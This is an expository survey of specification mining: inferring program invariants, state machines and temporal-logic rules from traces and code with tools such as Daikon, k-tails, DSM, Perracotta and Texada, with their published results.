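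One example was DisjSets, a class of about 30 lines that records which numbers belong to the same group. Daikon reported 144 conditions, and ESC/Java's annotation language could express 82 of them. ESC/Java proved 80, more than half of which followed from others. One of the two it could not prove was a precondition on the class's array, in which each entry either points to another member of its group or marks the group's leader. The precondition required that the second-to-last entry not point to the last. It held in the recorded runs only because no test had joined those two elements in that way.

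Nimmer and Ernst (2002), in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, extended the experiment to eleven Java programs of 28 to 1,031 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. These included textbook data structures, a class from Java's standard library and a program that computes driving directions. For each, Nimmer and Ernst looked for the smallest set of changes to Daikon's output that would let ESC/Java prove every condition and the absence of run-time errors.

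Daikon reported 554 conditions, and ESC/Java proved 530 of them, or 96%. Nimmer and Ernst had to add 55 more, so Daikon supplied 91% of the conditions in the final versions. Most of the 24 conditions that ESC/Java could not prove were true. In a class for polynomials, for instance, Daikon correctly found that a certain method never returns zero. The proof depends on the class never storing a zero coefficient, which ESC/Java's language could not express.

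Daikon could not express most of the missing conditions. Thirteen of them concerned QueueAr, a queue stored in an array, which wraps around to the start of the array when it reaches the end. Which slots are unused depends on whether the queue is currently wrapped around, and Daikon had no template complex enough to express that those slots are empty.

These percentages come from a fairly favourable setup. Nimmer and Ernst did not count conditions that ESC/Java could not express or that followed from others. They also added tests for all but one of the programs, often using Daikon's output to see what the existing tests lacked. In the original tests for dividing polynomials, for example, every negative coefficient had −1 as its numerator. Adding tests took less than half an hour per program, except for the driving directions program, which took three hours.

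Unit tests, which check one class in isolation, gave the worst results. They often called a method only three or four times and concentrated on unusual cases. Tests of a complete system containing the class worked better, because they used the class as a real program would.

A false condition can be useful if it leads someone to look at what the tests left out. For Java's Vector class, which stores a list, Daikon reported that no element was ever null when the method toString ran. The tests had executed all the code but had never tried a list with a null element. Investigating this condition revealed that toString crashed on such lists.

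A proof from ESC/Java also doesn't guarantee that a property holds, because ESC/Java ignores arithmetic overflow and assumes that a loop body runs at most once. The two-variable loop needs a hundred passes to finish, so under this assumption no run gets past it, and ESC/Java could accept any postcondition.

Like Dafny, ESC/Java assumes a method's precondition when it checks the body, and it checks the precondition only at calls to the method. If "y is 1" becomes a precondition of inc, the verifier can prove "the new number is the old number plus 1". Even a perfect verifier would accept both conditions unless it also checked a call that passes a number other than 1.

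In *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications*, Nimmer and Ernst proposed starting Houdini from Daikon's output instead of its own guesses. Houdini could then remove the conditions that the verifier rejects.

To see how much false conditions hinder people, Nimmer and Ernst, in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, gave 41 programmers who had never used ESC/Java up to an hour to annotate a small class so that it produced no warnings. Each worked on two of three classes: DisjSets, QueueAr and StackAr, a stack stored in an array. Some had no help, and some had a reimplementation of Houdini. The others started from Daikon's output, which came from one of three test suites. The "tiny" suites were little more than examples of how to call the class, the "small" ones took a few minutes to improve, and the "good" ones took about half an hour to write. The share of Daikon's conditions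 that were correct depended heavily on the suite:

| Class | Tiny suite | Small suite | Good suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisjSets | 65% | 71% | 94% |
| StackAr | 54% | 83% | 100% |
| QueueAr | 37% | 47% | 74% |

No participant finished QueueAr. On the other two classes, 36% of attempts without a tool succeeded, compared with 71% with Houdini or Daikon. Everyone who started from a good test suite finished both, but the groups were too small to establish a difference between the tools.

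Even the output from the tiny suites helped people get further than they did without a tool. Most said that wrong conditions were easy to remove because ESC/Java's warnings pointed to them, although about a third of those with output from tiny or small suites complained about the amount of text. DisjSets caused more trouble because, in its tiny and small suites, every entry that pointed to another element happened to point to one with a lower number, as in the textbook diagrams that participants received. Some participants believed this was a rule and spent time trying to prove it.

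## Mining state machines from sequences of operations

The conditions that Daikon reports relate values at one point in a program. They can't express that a program must open a file before reading it, because that rule concerns the order of operations. Ammons and colleagues inferred such rules as finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states connected by arrows, each labeled with an operation. It accepts a sequence of operations if some path of arrows with those labels leads from the start state to a final state. A machine for files might have an "open" arrow from the start state to a second state, a "read" arrow from the second state back to itself, and a "close" arrow from the second state to a final state. It accepts "open close" and "open read read close" but rejects "read close".

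Houdini and Daikon describe a single program. Ammons and colleagues wanted rules about an interface, the set of functions a library offers to other programs. These rules should hold in every program that uses the library.

### From a trace to scenarios

Their running example is the network server that makes fourteen calls. They recorded the calls by replacing each library function with a wrapper that calls the real function and writes its name, arguments and return value to a file. In the trace, the call to socket returns 7, which later calls use to refer to this socket. The first call to accept returns 8, which refers to a new socket for one client, and the second returns 10, for another client.

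The calls on socket 8 are independent of those on socket 10, so the next step finds which calls depend on which. For this, an expert must list, once for each interface, which arguments and return values change an object's state and which use it. For sockets, read and write only use the state, while bind and listen also change it. The tool then links each call that uses a socket to the latest call that changed that socket's state. So bind depends on socket, listen depends on bind, and both accepts depend on listen. Each read or write depends on the accept that created its socket.

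The user also names a seed, a function around which the tool collects related calls. If the seed is accept, the tool builds one scenario for each accept in the trace. Each scenario contains that accept, a limited number of the nearest calls it depends on, and a limited number of the nearest calls that depend on it. The fourteen calls yield two scenarios. The first is socket, bind, listen, accept, read, write, read, write, close, and the second is the same but with only one read and one write.

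The choice of seed limits what the miner can find. The last call in the trace closes the original socket, and the server skips this call when it exits early. The call depends on listen and not on accept, so it appears in neither scenario, although Ammons and colleagues include it in the finished machine they draw for this example. To mine a rule about it, the user would need another seed, such as socket, and a size limit large enough to reach the end of the trace.

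The tool then makes the scenarios as similar as possible. It drops arguments that carry no dependence, such as buffer addresses, and replaces the numbers 8 and 10 with the same name. It also puts calls into a standard order wherever the dependences allow. Reads and writes on the same socket don't depend on each other, so "read write read write" becomes "read read write write". With one letter for each kind of call, the two scenarios are now ABCDEEFFG and ABCDEFG. The standard order makes patterns easier to find, but it prevents the miner from learning whether a server must read before it writes.

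### Merging states

The remaining task is to turn the strings into a machine that also accepts reasonable sequences nobody recorded. Ammons and colleagues used a variant of k-tails, an algorithm Biermann and Feldman published in 1972. The traces "open read close" and "open read read close" are enough to show how k-tails works.

The algorithm first builds a prefix tree, a state machine that accepts exactly the recorded traces, where traces share a path until they differ. For each state, it then lists the sequences of at most k operations that lead from that state to the end of a trace. Finally, it merges states that have the same list.

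| State | Operations so far | Endings, k = 1 | Endings, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | open | none | read close |
| 2 | open read | close | close; read close |
| 3 | open read read | close | close |
| Two final states | a complete trace | the empty ending | the empty ending |

With k = 1, states 0 and 1 merge because neither can reach the end in one step. The "open" arrow now leads from the merged state back to itself. States 2 and 3 also merge, which turns the second "read" into a loop. The resulting machine accepts any number of opens, including none, followed by one or more reads and a close. It therefore accepts "read close", in which a program reads a file it never opened.

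With k = 2 or more, only the two final states merge, so the machine accepts only the two recorded traces. No value of k produces the obvious rule from these traces. With a third trace containing three reads and k = 2, the states after the first and second reads would have the same endings and would merge. The machine would then accept an open, one or more reads and a close.

Many later versions, including the one that Ammons and colleagues describe, compare the next k operations instead of complete endings. Kabir, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristic-based Mining of Service Behavioral Models from Interaction Traces*, show that this version has a similar problem. In their example, a shop ships goods to regular customers after they pay and to premium customers before they pay. With one trace from each kind of customer and k = 1, the inferred machine lets a regular customer receive the goods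 without paying. With k = 2, it still accepts a premium order shipped twice.

In general, a small k merges too many states and a large k too few. In *Size and Accuracy in Model Inference*, Busany, Maoz and Yulazari note that large machines are more accurate but harder to understand, and they replace the single k with several parameters to control the trade-off more finely.

Some miners first infer ordering rules, such as "every order is eventually followed by a shipment", and block any merge that would violate one. Kabir and colleagues note that this doesn't help in the shop example, because both kinds of customer order, pay and receive goods. They instead look for repetition within a single trace and infer a loop only if an operation repeats often enough and other traces support it. In another of their examples, a service asks security questions after four failed logins. A miner that accepts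 two repetitions as enough evidence would infer that users can keep trying forever. Kabir and colleagues recommend requiring five repetitions in this case, but someone can only do that if they already suspect a limit.

### Why correct examples are not enough

These difficulties extend beyond k-tails. Ammons and colleagues describe four versions of the mining problem, each easier than the one before, and none has a general solution that is both exact and efficient.

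In the most ambitious version, the miner receives traces that aren't labeled as correct or incorrect, and must find a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the correct ones. Such a machine may not exist. For example, if a program can reserve any number of memory blocks and then releases them all, a finite-state machine can't check that the two counts match, because it would need a different state for every possible count. Ammons and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how many objects a scenario may contain. A scenario that follows only one block is always "reserve, release", however many blocks the program uses.

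The second version adds the assumption that the correct scenarios form a regular language, which means that some finite-state machine accepts exactly those scenarios. The problem is still impossible, because nothing connects the examples to the correct answer, so the examples could all be bugs.

In the third version, the miner receives an endless sequence of correct examples in which every correct scenario eventually appears. After each example, the miner proposes a machine. It succeeds if it eventually proposes a correct machine and never changes it afterwards. This is a form of identification in the limit, which E. Mark Gold defined in 1967. According to Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, not even the regular languages can be learned from correct examples alone.

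A rule about files shows why. Suppose the correct rule is either "open, at most n reads, close" for some number n, or the same rule with any number of reads. An adversary who chooses the examples begins by showing "open close" again and again. The miner must eventually propose "no reads", or it would fail if that were the correct rule. The adversary then adds a trace with one read and alternates between the two traces until the miner proposes "at most one read", then adds a trace with two reads, and so on. Every number of reads eventually appears, so the correct rule is "any number", but the miner proposes a finite limit infinitely many times and never settles. A miner that settled on "any number" earlier would fail whenever the correct rule had a limit.

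*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a similar proof with evenly spaced whole numbers in place of traces. The difficulty arises because one candidate set can contain another, and examples from the smaller set never contradict the larger one. This doesn't require rules with a finite limit, since all the candidate sets in the proof are infinite.

A miner needs other information to choose between them, such as examples of incorrect scenarios. If the sequence includes every possible scenario, each labelled correct or incorrect, the miner can go through all finite-state machines in a fixed order, from small to large, and always propose the first one that fits the labels so far. Each wrong machine ahead of the right one eventually conflicts with a label, so the miner reaches the right one and stays there. Gold's abstract reports that labels make even the context-sensitive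 languages learnable, a much larger class than the regular ones.

Alternatively, the learner may know in advance that the answer belongs to a restricted class. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which classes are suitable, and *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) restates the condition. Each language in the class must have a finite set of examples that rules out every smaller candidate inside it, and the learner must be able to find that set. The rule "any number of reads" has no such set, because any finite collection of traces has a longest one, and a rule that caps reads at that length also fits every trace.

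Even when a class is suitable, there may be no way to tell when the miner has finished. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner can propose "even length" until a string of odd length appears, then switch to "all strings". It will eventually be right in either case, but no fixed number of examples guarantees that it is already right.

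Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that, for any list of infinite languages, a learner shown examples from one of them can eventually produce only new, correct strings, even if it never identifies the language. This could supply new call sequences for testing a library. But the learner's strings may come from only a narrow part of the language, so a verifier can't use them to decide which sequences to reject. According to *Language Generation* (2025), the number of examples needed for finite collections of regular languages can grow as an exponential of an exponential in the size of the collection.

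Ammons and colleagues used a third kind of information, how often each scenario occurs. In their fourth version of the problem, each arrow of the correct machine has a probability, and the machine generates the examples at random. Correct scenarios are likely and incorrect ones unlikely. The miner only has to find a machine whose probabilities are close to the right ones, and it may fail occasionally. But it must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the machine and the precision required. Ammons and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Michael Kearns and others that rules out such a miner for reasonable measures of closeness. An efficient method exists for deterministic machines without loops, but many interfaces require loops, such as repeated reads. They therefore chose a learner that works well in practice but has no guarantee.

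### Treating common behaviour as correct

Frequencies also help the miner deal with bugs in the traces. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, summarizes the common-behaviour assumption as "Common behavior is correct behavior" and describes the method as taking a vote. Ammons and colleagues expected traces to contain fewer errors than the program's code, because a program that people use has presumably passed some tests. They expected the vote to remove most of the remaining errors.

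Their learner modifies k-tails to merge states that are about equally likely to produce the same next k operations, and it records how often the scenarios use each arrow. The resulting state machine usually has a small core of frequently used arrows surrounded by many rare ones, partly because the size limit cuts scenarios off at arbitrary places. A second program, the corer, removes the rare arrows.

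The corer calculates how likely a sequence is to use each arrow at least once, and removes the arrows below a cutoff. If a few recorded runs of the server had left a socket open, the corer should remove the arrow that allows it. Removing arrows with low counts wouldn't work, because some of them are essential. In one example, the arrows of a loop have counts of 10,000, while the arrows from the start and to the end have counts of 5, even though every sequence has to use both. After removing the unlikely arrows, the corer discards the probabilities and leaves an ordinary finite-state machine for a person to inspect.

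Ammons and colleagues tested the method on programs for X11, a system that displays windows on Unix computers. They looked for a rule about the selection, which programs use to cut and paste between one another. According to the X11 manual, a program that claims the selection must pass along the time of the event, such as a mouse click, that prompted the claim. One of the researchers ran 17 programs for a few minutes each, which produced 96 scenarios.

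When they trained the miner on all the programs together, it did not find the rule. There were few traces, and several violated the rule. So they switched to a procedure with more human involvement. They mined a machine from one program, had an expert check it, and compared the other programs with it one at a time. If a program's trace passed, they added it to the training set. If it failed, the expert decided whether the program or the machine was wrong, and widened the machine if necessary.

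Of the 15 programs they checked this way, four passed, which spared the expert from inspecting them, and eleven failed. Six failed because the machine was still too narrow, and five of these were among the first six programs that the expert or the machine accepted. Three broke the rule harmlessly, because they used the selection for their own communication rather than for cutting and pasting. The other two had bugs. Ammons and colleagues expected the share of false alarms to keep falling with more programs. They also concluded that the manual should say more clearly when the rule applies.

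The finished machine had six states and nine arrows and closely matched the rule in the manual. It also showed that programs commonly claim the selection repeatedly until a second call confirms that they have it, which the rule doesn't mention.

The expert had to remove the rare behaviour by hand because there were too few scenarios for the corer to work with. Ammons and colleagues later compared the expert's choices with the corer's results. The machine had 27 states before pruning, and the expert kept 12. The corer's likelihoods conflicted with the expert's choices for five states. Three that the expert kept had likelihoods of 5%, 6% and 9%, while two that the expert removed had likelihoods of 13% and 20%. No cutoff could have reproduced the expert's choices, because some correct behaviour was rarer than some of the behaviour the expert rejected.

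The experiment gives only limited support to the assumption that common behaviour is correct. Five of the 16 programs broke the rule, and relying on the majority worked only after a person had chosen which traces to include. The three harmless violations also show that which behaviour is common depends on what the sampled programs are doing. If most of them had used the selection for private communication, the majority would have followed a different rule.

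### Deep Specification Mining

Many later miners keep the prefix tree and change the way they decide which states to merge, as *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) notes. Le and Lo (2018), in *Deep Specification Mining*, used a recurrent neural network for this decision. Such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a list of numbers from each step to the next, so its output can depend on everything it has read. The network is only a tool here, and the finished machine describes a class in an ordinary Java library. (Extracting a machine that describes the network itself is a separate problem.)

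Le and Lo's tool, DSM, first runs a test generator called Randoop, which produced between about 14,000 and 550,000 tests for each class. Le and Lo excluded tests that reveal errors, because an error usually cuts the trace short. Ammons and colleagues recorded what real programs usually do with a library, while traces from generated tests show what the library allows, whether or not any programmer would want to do it.

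DSM trains the network to predict the next method call from the calls before it. It then builds a prefix tree from a subset of the traces and describes each state by the methods already called and the probability the network assigns to each method coming next. In the file example, the methods already called would distinguish the start state from the state after "open", two states that k-tails merged when k was 1.

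Two standard clustering algorithms then group states with similar descriptions, and each group becomes one state. Because nobody knows the right number of groups, DSM tries every number from 2 to 20 with both algorithms, which gives 38 machines. To choose among them, it estimates each machine's recall and precision from the traces. Recall is the share of recorded traces that the machine accepts. The precision estimate falls when the machine allows pairs of consecutive calls that never occur in the traces. DSM returns the machine with the highest F-measure, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

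Le and Lo evaluated DSM on 11 classes by comparing its mined machines with reference machines written by other researchers. Le and Lo had revised some of these reference machines. Precision was the share of sequences generated from the mined machine that the reference machine accepts, and recall was the share generated from the reference machine that the mined machine accepts. DSM's average F-measure was 72.0%, compared with 56.1% for the best competing miner and 54.7% for k-tails with k = 1. The paper's headline improvement of 28% is relative to the best competitor's score, and equals about 16 percentage points.

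The averages conceal large differences between classes. This table compares DSM with k-tails and with the best result for each class from four miners that also use Daikon's likely invariants:

| Class | DSM | k-tails, k = 1 | Best with Daikon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 100% | 100% | 95.4% |
| HashMap | 86.7% | 37.4% | 68.9% |
| Hashtable | 79.9% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| LinkedList | 31.0% | 26.0% | 86.0% |
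| ArrayList | 22.2% | 5.6% | 36.0% |

On Signature, k-tails already recovered the reference machine, so the neural network could not improve the result. On LinkedList, the miners with access to values did far better than DSM. Much of the gap is probably because the reference machine distinguishes empty lists from non-empty ones. A variable that holds the list's length shows this directly, but DSM has to infer it from the sequence of method names.

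The competing miners received traces from only one of Randoop's 20 runs, because several miners ran out of memory or time on the full set. K-tails averaged only 33.4% even with all the traces, so the smaller set doesn't seem to have put it at a disadvantage. The type of recurrent network made a modest difference to DSM, which normally uses an LSTM, a design that retains information over long sequences. Replacing the LSTM with a simpler recurrent network lowered DSM's average to 66.7%, and another design with a memory mechanism similar to the LSTM's gave 71.3%.

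Le and Lo also used DSM to detect malicious Android apps. They used 102 pairs of apps, each a harmless app and a copy with malicious code added. DSM learned from the harmless app which calls usually come just before a sensitive one, such as a call that reads the phone's location. A sandbox, which monitors the app while it runs, then raised an alarm if a sensitive call followed an unfamiliar sequence. An earlier sandbox, Boxmate, checked only whether the app had made the same sensitive call before.

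| Method | Malicious apps detected, of 102 | False alarms, of 510 |
|---|---|---|
| DSM | 93 | 112 |
| k-tails, k = 1 | 94 | 160 |
| Boxmate | 77 | 89 |

Le and Lo measured false alarms by training each method on traces from four test generators and testing it on harmless runs from a fifth. DSM detected almost as many malicious apps as k-tails and raised far fewer false alarms, but it still flagged 22% of the harmless cases. For this use, the mined machine only has to describe the harmless version's behavior well enough to detect a change.

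### A large program

The 11 library classes are small, with 5 to 21 methods studied in each. Mashhadi and Hemmati (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Practicality of Specification Mining Algorithms*, tried state-machine miners on a commercial drone's autopilot, which has more than 500,000 lines of C code. They wanted to help developers find bugs, so they recorded tests that triggered two known bugs. They used an open-source tool that implements several algorithms, including k-tails, and can add conditions on variables to a machine's arrows.

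Recording everything produced hundreds of gigabytes within minutes. Mashhadi and Hemmati therefore asked the developers which functions and variables mattered for each bug, which reduced the traces to between 60,000 and 200,000 events. Removing consecutive repetitions shortened some traces by up to another 98%. They ran the tool in 60 configurations on each trace, with a five-minute limit that they set after some runs without one took up to four days. Even with the shorter traces, 75% of the runs failed. Of all runs, 40% exceeded the time limit, 28% overflowed the stack through recursion, and 7% ran out of memory.

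The successful runs didn't help with the bugs either, because the machines contained no conditions on variables. In one case, the developers had selected two functions that always alternated. Each call was enough to predict the next, so the algorithm didn't search for a condition on variables, and the machine showed only the alternation.

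## Mining rules about order from templates

Learning a state machine is hard partly because the miner must infer the machine's structure as well as the operations in it. The task becomes much easier if a person fixes the shape of the rule in advance, for example "every A is followed by B", and the miner only looks for operations that fit the blanks. With n operations there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs to try, and the miner can check each pair separately. But a rule about two operations describes only a small part of an interface.

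### Beliefs in the source code of Linux

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for such rules in the source code of two operating systems, Linux and OpenBSD. They didn't run the code, so they could also check drivers for devices they didn't own. Hundreds or thousands of developers had contributed to Linux, and hardly anyone had written down its rules. Engler and colleagues inferred the rules from what the code implied about its programmers' beliefs.

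Some code shows for certain what its programmer believed. One Linux driver tests whether a pointer is null and, if it is, reads data through that pointer to print an error message. The test implies that the pointer is null at that point, but the read implies that it isn't. A checker can report this contradiction without knowing which belief is correct. On Linux 2.4.7, three checkers for contradictory or redundant uses of pointers found 205 bugs and raised 40 false alarms.

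Rules about order are less certain. If a function calls "lock" and later "unlock", the programmer may believe that the two belong together, or the order may be a coincidence. Engler and colleagues therefore treated every plausible pair as a rule and counted how often the code obeyed it. Let n be the number of code paths that contain the first call, and e the number on which the second call follows. They scored each rule with a standard statistic:

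z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

They usually set p₀ to 0.9. The numerator is then the share of paths that obey the rule minus 90%. The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly how far that share would stray from 90% by chance in a sample of n paths.

For a rule that the code keeps 990 times in 1,000, the numerator is 0.09 and the denominator is √(0.09/1000), or about 0.0095, so z is about 9.5. For a rule it keeps 10 times in 10, the numerator is slightly larger, 0.10, but the denominator is √(0.09/10), or about 0.095, so z is only about 1.05. The rule with ten violations therefore ranks far above the rule with none. Assuming that the common behaviour is correct, those ten violations are probably bugs, whereas a rule that the code never breaks doesn't help find any.

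At first, Engler and colleagues chose a cutoff for z, accepted every rule above it, and pooled all the violations. A low cutoff produced too many false alarms, and a high one left nothing interesting. They then ranked the violations and read down the list until false alarms became too frequent, so they no longer had to choose a cutoff in advance. They also ranked a violation higher if its function paired the two calls correctly on other paths. This lowered the rank of a common kind of false alarm, a function that only acquires a lock and leaves another function to release it.

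To limit the number of pairs, they considered only a few common patterns, such as consecutive calls with the same variable as their first argument. They also favoured function names containing words like "lock" or "release". In Linux 2.4.1, the violations they inspected included 23 errors and 11 false alarms. (They print the same counts for another rule, that a program must not use memory after freeing it, so one set may be a copying mistake.) In all 23 errors, the code failed to undo an operation when something else went wrong. One function acquired the lock for the whole kernel and returned early without releasing it. Programmers had copied this mistake, so it appeared in five drivers. Copying also weakens the statistic, because the formula counts each copy as independent evidence.

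*From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, 2006) later introduced a probabilistic model that combines many kinds of evidence about a rule.

### Perracotta and imperfect traces

*Perracotta* (Yang, Evans and colleagues, 2006) applies templates to traces, where related calls can be far apart in the code. Analysis of source code finds mainly rules about calls that are close together. The paper's main template requires two operations, P and S, to alternate strictly (P, S, P, S and so on). The miner keeps a table with a row and a column for every distinct operation, and each cell records whether one pair has alternated so far. Reading an operation can change only the cells in its own row and column, so with n distinct operations and a trace of length L, the running time is proportional to nL, although there are about n² pairs.

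A miner that required perfect alternation would discard a rule at the first violation, and real traces contain bugs as well as tests that misuse functions on purpose. For each pair, Perracotta therefore splits the trace into groups of one or more Ps followed by one or more Ss, and calculates the share of groups that are exactly PS. Suppose a program acquires and releases a lock 99 times and then acquires it three more times without releasing it. The last three acquisitions form a single faulty group, so the rule scores 99/100, or 0.99. Unlike z, this score does not account for sample size. In two of their three experiments, Yang and colleagues compensated by ignoring operations that occurred fewer than ten times.

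Yang and colleagues' largest experiment used 17 traces of the Windows kernel and core components, with 5.8 million events. Perracotta analyzed them in 14 minutes and found 7,611 rules that scored at least 0.90, too many to read. Two filters reduced them to 142. One discarded a pair if the first function could itself lead to a call to the second, since such a rule is of little use to a programmer. The other kept only pairs with similar names, such as ExAcquireFastMutexUnsafe and ExReleaseFastMutexUnsafe, which share four of their five words. Yang and colleagues judged 56 of the 142 rules useful, but nobody knows how many useful rules the filters discarded. Without the traces, 572 pairs of functions would have passed the two filters, instead of 142.

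Perracotta found four of the 16 rules that came with Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, a tool for checking device drivers. It missed seven because they involved operations that never occurred in the traces, and five because they did not fit the template.

Yang and colleagues gave ten of the mined rules to a verifier. It found a path in the NTFS file system that acquired the same lock twice without releasing it in between, which could freeze the system. The Windows team confirmed and fixed the bug. But interpreting the verifier's results took about a day for one rule.

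Perracotta can also join its pairs into longer rules. If A alternates with B, B with C, and A with C, it reports the chain A, B, C. On JBoss, a server for Java applications, the longest chain was almost identical to a diagram in the official specification for transactions. The chain lacked one step of the diagram because a program could make either of two calls at that point, and the template cannot express a choice between calls.

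### Linear temporal logic

Perracotta's templates are built into the program, so a user who wants a different one has to change the code. Texada, which Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh (2015) presented in *General LTL Specification Mining*, accepts any template written in linear temporal logic, or LTL. This notation adds a few operators about time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Each formula is true or false at a given position in a trace:

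| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next position |
| F p | p is true now or at some later position |
| G p | p is true now and at every later position |
| p W q | p stays true until q occurs, or to the end if q never occurs |

Two formulas cover many of the rules that people want to mine. The first, G(x → XFy), means that whenever x occurs, y occurs at some later position. The second, ¬y W x, means that y cannot occur until x has.

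With "open" for x and "read" for y, the second formula rejects "read close", the sequence that k-tails wrongly accepted. But it still accepts "open close read", because it allows anything after the first "open". Longer formulas are more precise. The formula for Perracotta's alternation has three conditions: no y before the first x, no second x until a y has occurred, and no second y until another x has occurred. Texada comes with 67 templates, including Perracotta's, so users don't have to write every formula.

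### How Texada fills in and checks a template

Lemieux and colleagues illustrate the method with four short traces from a login system:

```
1: login attempt, guest login, auth failed, authorized
2: login attempt, auth failed, login attempt, authorized
3: login attempt, auth failed, login attempt, auth failed
4: login attempt, auth failed, login attempt, guest login, authorized
```

The template is "x is always followed by y". There are four kinds of event, and Texada normally puts different events in the two blanks, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 candidates. Trace 3 eliminates "login attempt is always followed by authorized", because neither attempt succeeds. Trace 4 eliminates "guest login is always followed by auth failed". Only "guest login is always followed by authorized" is true of all four traces.

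A template with M blanks and a log with N kinds of event produce about N to the power M candidates, so the speed of each check matters. Texada can check a candidate with either a linear method or a map method. The linear method goes through the trace and applies the definition of each operator in turn. The map method first lists the positions at which each event occurs. In trace 1, numbered from 0, "guest login" occurs at position 1 and "authorized" at position 3. Only a guest login at position 3 or later could break the rule, and there is none, so the miner can skip the rest of the trace. The map method is faster for many templates, but it can't count how often a rule was kept or broken.

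### Support and confidence

Those counts measure the evidence for a rule. For "x is always followed by y", the support is the number of times x occurs, and the confidence is the fraction of those occurrences that are followed by y. (Texada calls the first number "support potential" and uses "support" for the number of occurrences followed by y.) If a trace contains three guest logins and the system later authorizes two of them, the support is 3 and the confidence is 2/3.

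Texada counts only the positions at which the trace could have broken the rule, though for more complicated formulas it can only approximate this number. Counting every position at which the formula is true would not work, because "if x occurs, y follows" is true wherever x doesn't occur. A long trace with no x would then seem to strongly support the rule.

A user can set minimums for support and confidence. By default, Texada requires a confidence of 1 and no support, so it reports every rule that the log never breaks, including rules about events that never occur in some of the traces. A minimum support of 1 removes rules without any evidence, and a lower minimum confidence lets Texada report rules despite a few bugs in the traces. Of the two rules scored earlier with z, a minimum confidence of 1 keeps the one with 10 successes in 10 and discards the one with 990 in 1,000, while a minimum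 support of 100 and a minimum confidence of 0.9 do the opposite.

The minimums normally apply to each trace separately. They can also apply to the whole log, but this slows Texada down, because it can no longer drop a candidate at the first trace that breaks it.

### Speed and findings

Texada's flexibility makes it slower than Perracotta. Lemieux and colleagues compared the two on logs of 20 traces with 10,000 events each:

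| Miner | 120 kinds of event | 160 kinds | 260 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perracotta | 0.85 s | 0.97 s | 1.42 s |
| Texada | 2.42 s | 4.07 s | 10.21 s |

When the number of kinds of event increases from 120 to 260, the number of pairs grows by a factor of 4.7 and Texada's time by a factor of 4.2, but Perracotta's time less than doubles. Texada did better against Synoptic, another miner with a few fixed templates. In *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, Lemieux and Beschastnikh report a test with 980 kinds of event, or almost a million candidates per template. Texada took 59 seconds and Synoptic took 69.

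They also queried a log from a program that simulates five philosophers at a round table, a standard exercise in concurrent programming. There is one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs two to eat. The template G(x → ¬y), "whenever x is true, y is not", showed that no two neighbours ever ate at the same time. The template F(x ∧ y), "at some point x and y are both true", showed that philosophers who weren't neighbours did eat at the same time in every trace. The first result is a safety requirement, and the second shows that the program doesn't meet it by making everyone wait. Each query took less than 0.05 seconds on a log with 1,088 time points.

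The other log came from StackAr, the array-based stack from the Daikon experiments. Lemieux and Beschastnikh expected a program to add an element before removing one, but Texada's output did not include the rule "push always precedes pop". Instead, Texada reported that a pop came before the first push in every trace that contained a push. Another template showed that a test for emptiness came immediately after every call to pop. Lemieux and Beschastnikh concluded that pop probably runs this test itself, to protect against removing an element from an empty stack. As with Daikon, the missing rule was informative only to someone who expected it, and they acknowledge that Texada was useful in both cases because they knew what they were looking for.

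### Filling in numbers for control systems

So far, the blanks have stood for operations. The important rules for software that controls a car's engine concern quantities such as speed and pressure, so their blanks stand for numbers. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) reports that engineers often have only vague requirements, such as that a signal should eventually settle. The researchers wrote templates in parametric signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numeric comparisons to temporal logic and allows any of the numbers to be left blank. A template might be "the speed always stays below __ and the engine always stays below __ revolutions per minute".

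Their method needs a model that engineers can simulate, and it repeats two steps. First, it calculates the tightest numbers that fit all the simulations so far, because a loose limit would be true but useless, such as a rule that the car never exceeds the speed of light. Second, it searches for an input, such as a pattern of pressing the accelerator, that breaks the candidate rule. If it finds one, it adds that simulation to the others and recalculates the numbers. Otherwise, it returns the rule.

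The first step is fast because the method can find each limit by binary search, which halves the remaining range with every test. This works only if raising a number always makes the rule easier to satisfy, or always makes it harder. Raising a speed limit, for example, makes the rule easier to satisfy, because a run that stays below 130 mph also stays below 140. No algorithm can decide this condition for every template, but an automatic solver proved it for the templates that Jin and colleagues used on a model of an automatic transmission.

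The second step measures how close each run came to breaking the rule. For a limit of 120 mph, the measure is 120 minus the highest speed in the run, and a negative result means the run broke the rule. An optimization program varies the input and simulates again, trying to lower this number. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In the researchers' experience, tools that prove such rules by analyzing the model itself could not handle systems this complex.

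For the transmission model, the method found limits of 155 mph and 4,858 revolutions per minute. When two blanks depend on each other, there is no single tightest answer. Jin and colleagues also asked how quickly the car could reach 100 mph and how low the engine speed could stay while it did so. Tightening the time first gave 12.2 seconds and almost 5,000 revolutions per minute, while tightening the engine speed first gave 50 seconds and about 3,275.

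A failed search doesn't prove the rule, since the search may have missed an input that violates it. This happened with a rule about the shortest time that the transmission stays in second gear. Jin and colleagues obtained 1.79 seconds with one search program, but with another they found runs in which it stayed there for only about a tenth of a second. Gear changes are hard for such searches because the measure hardly changes until the gear does, so the optimizer has little to guide it.

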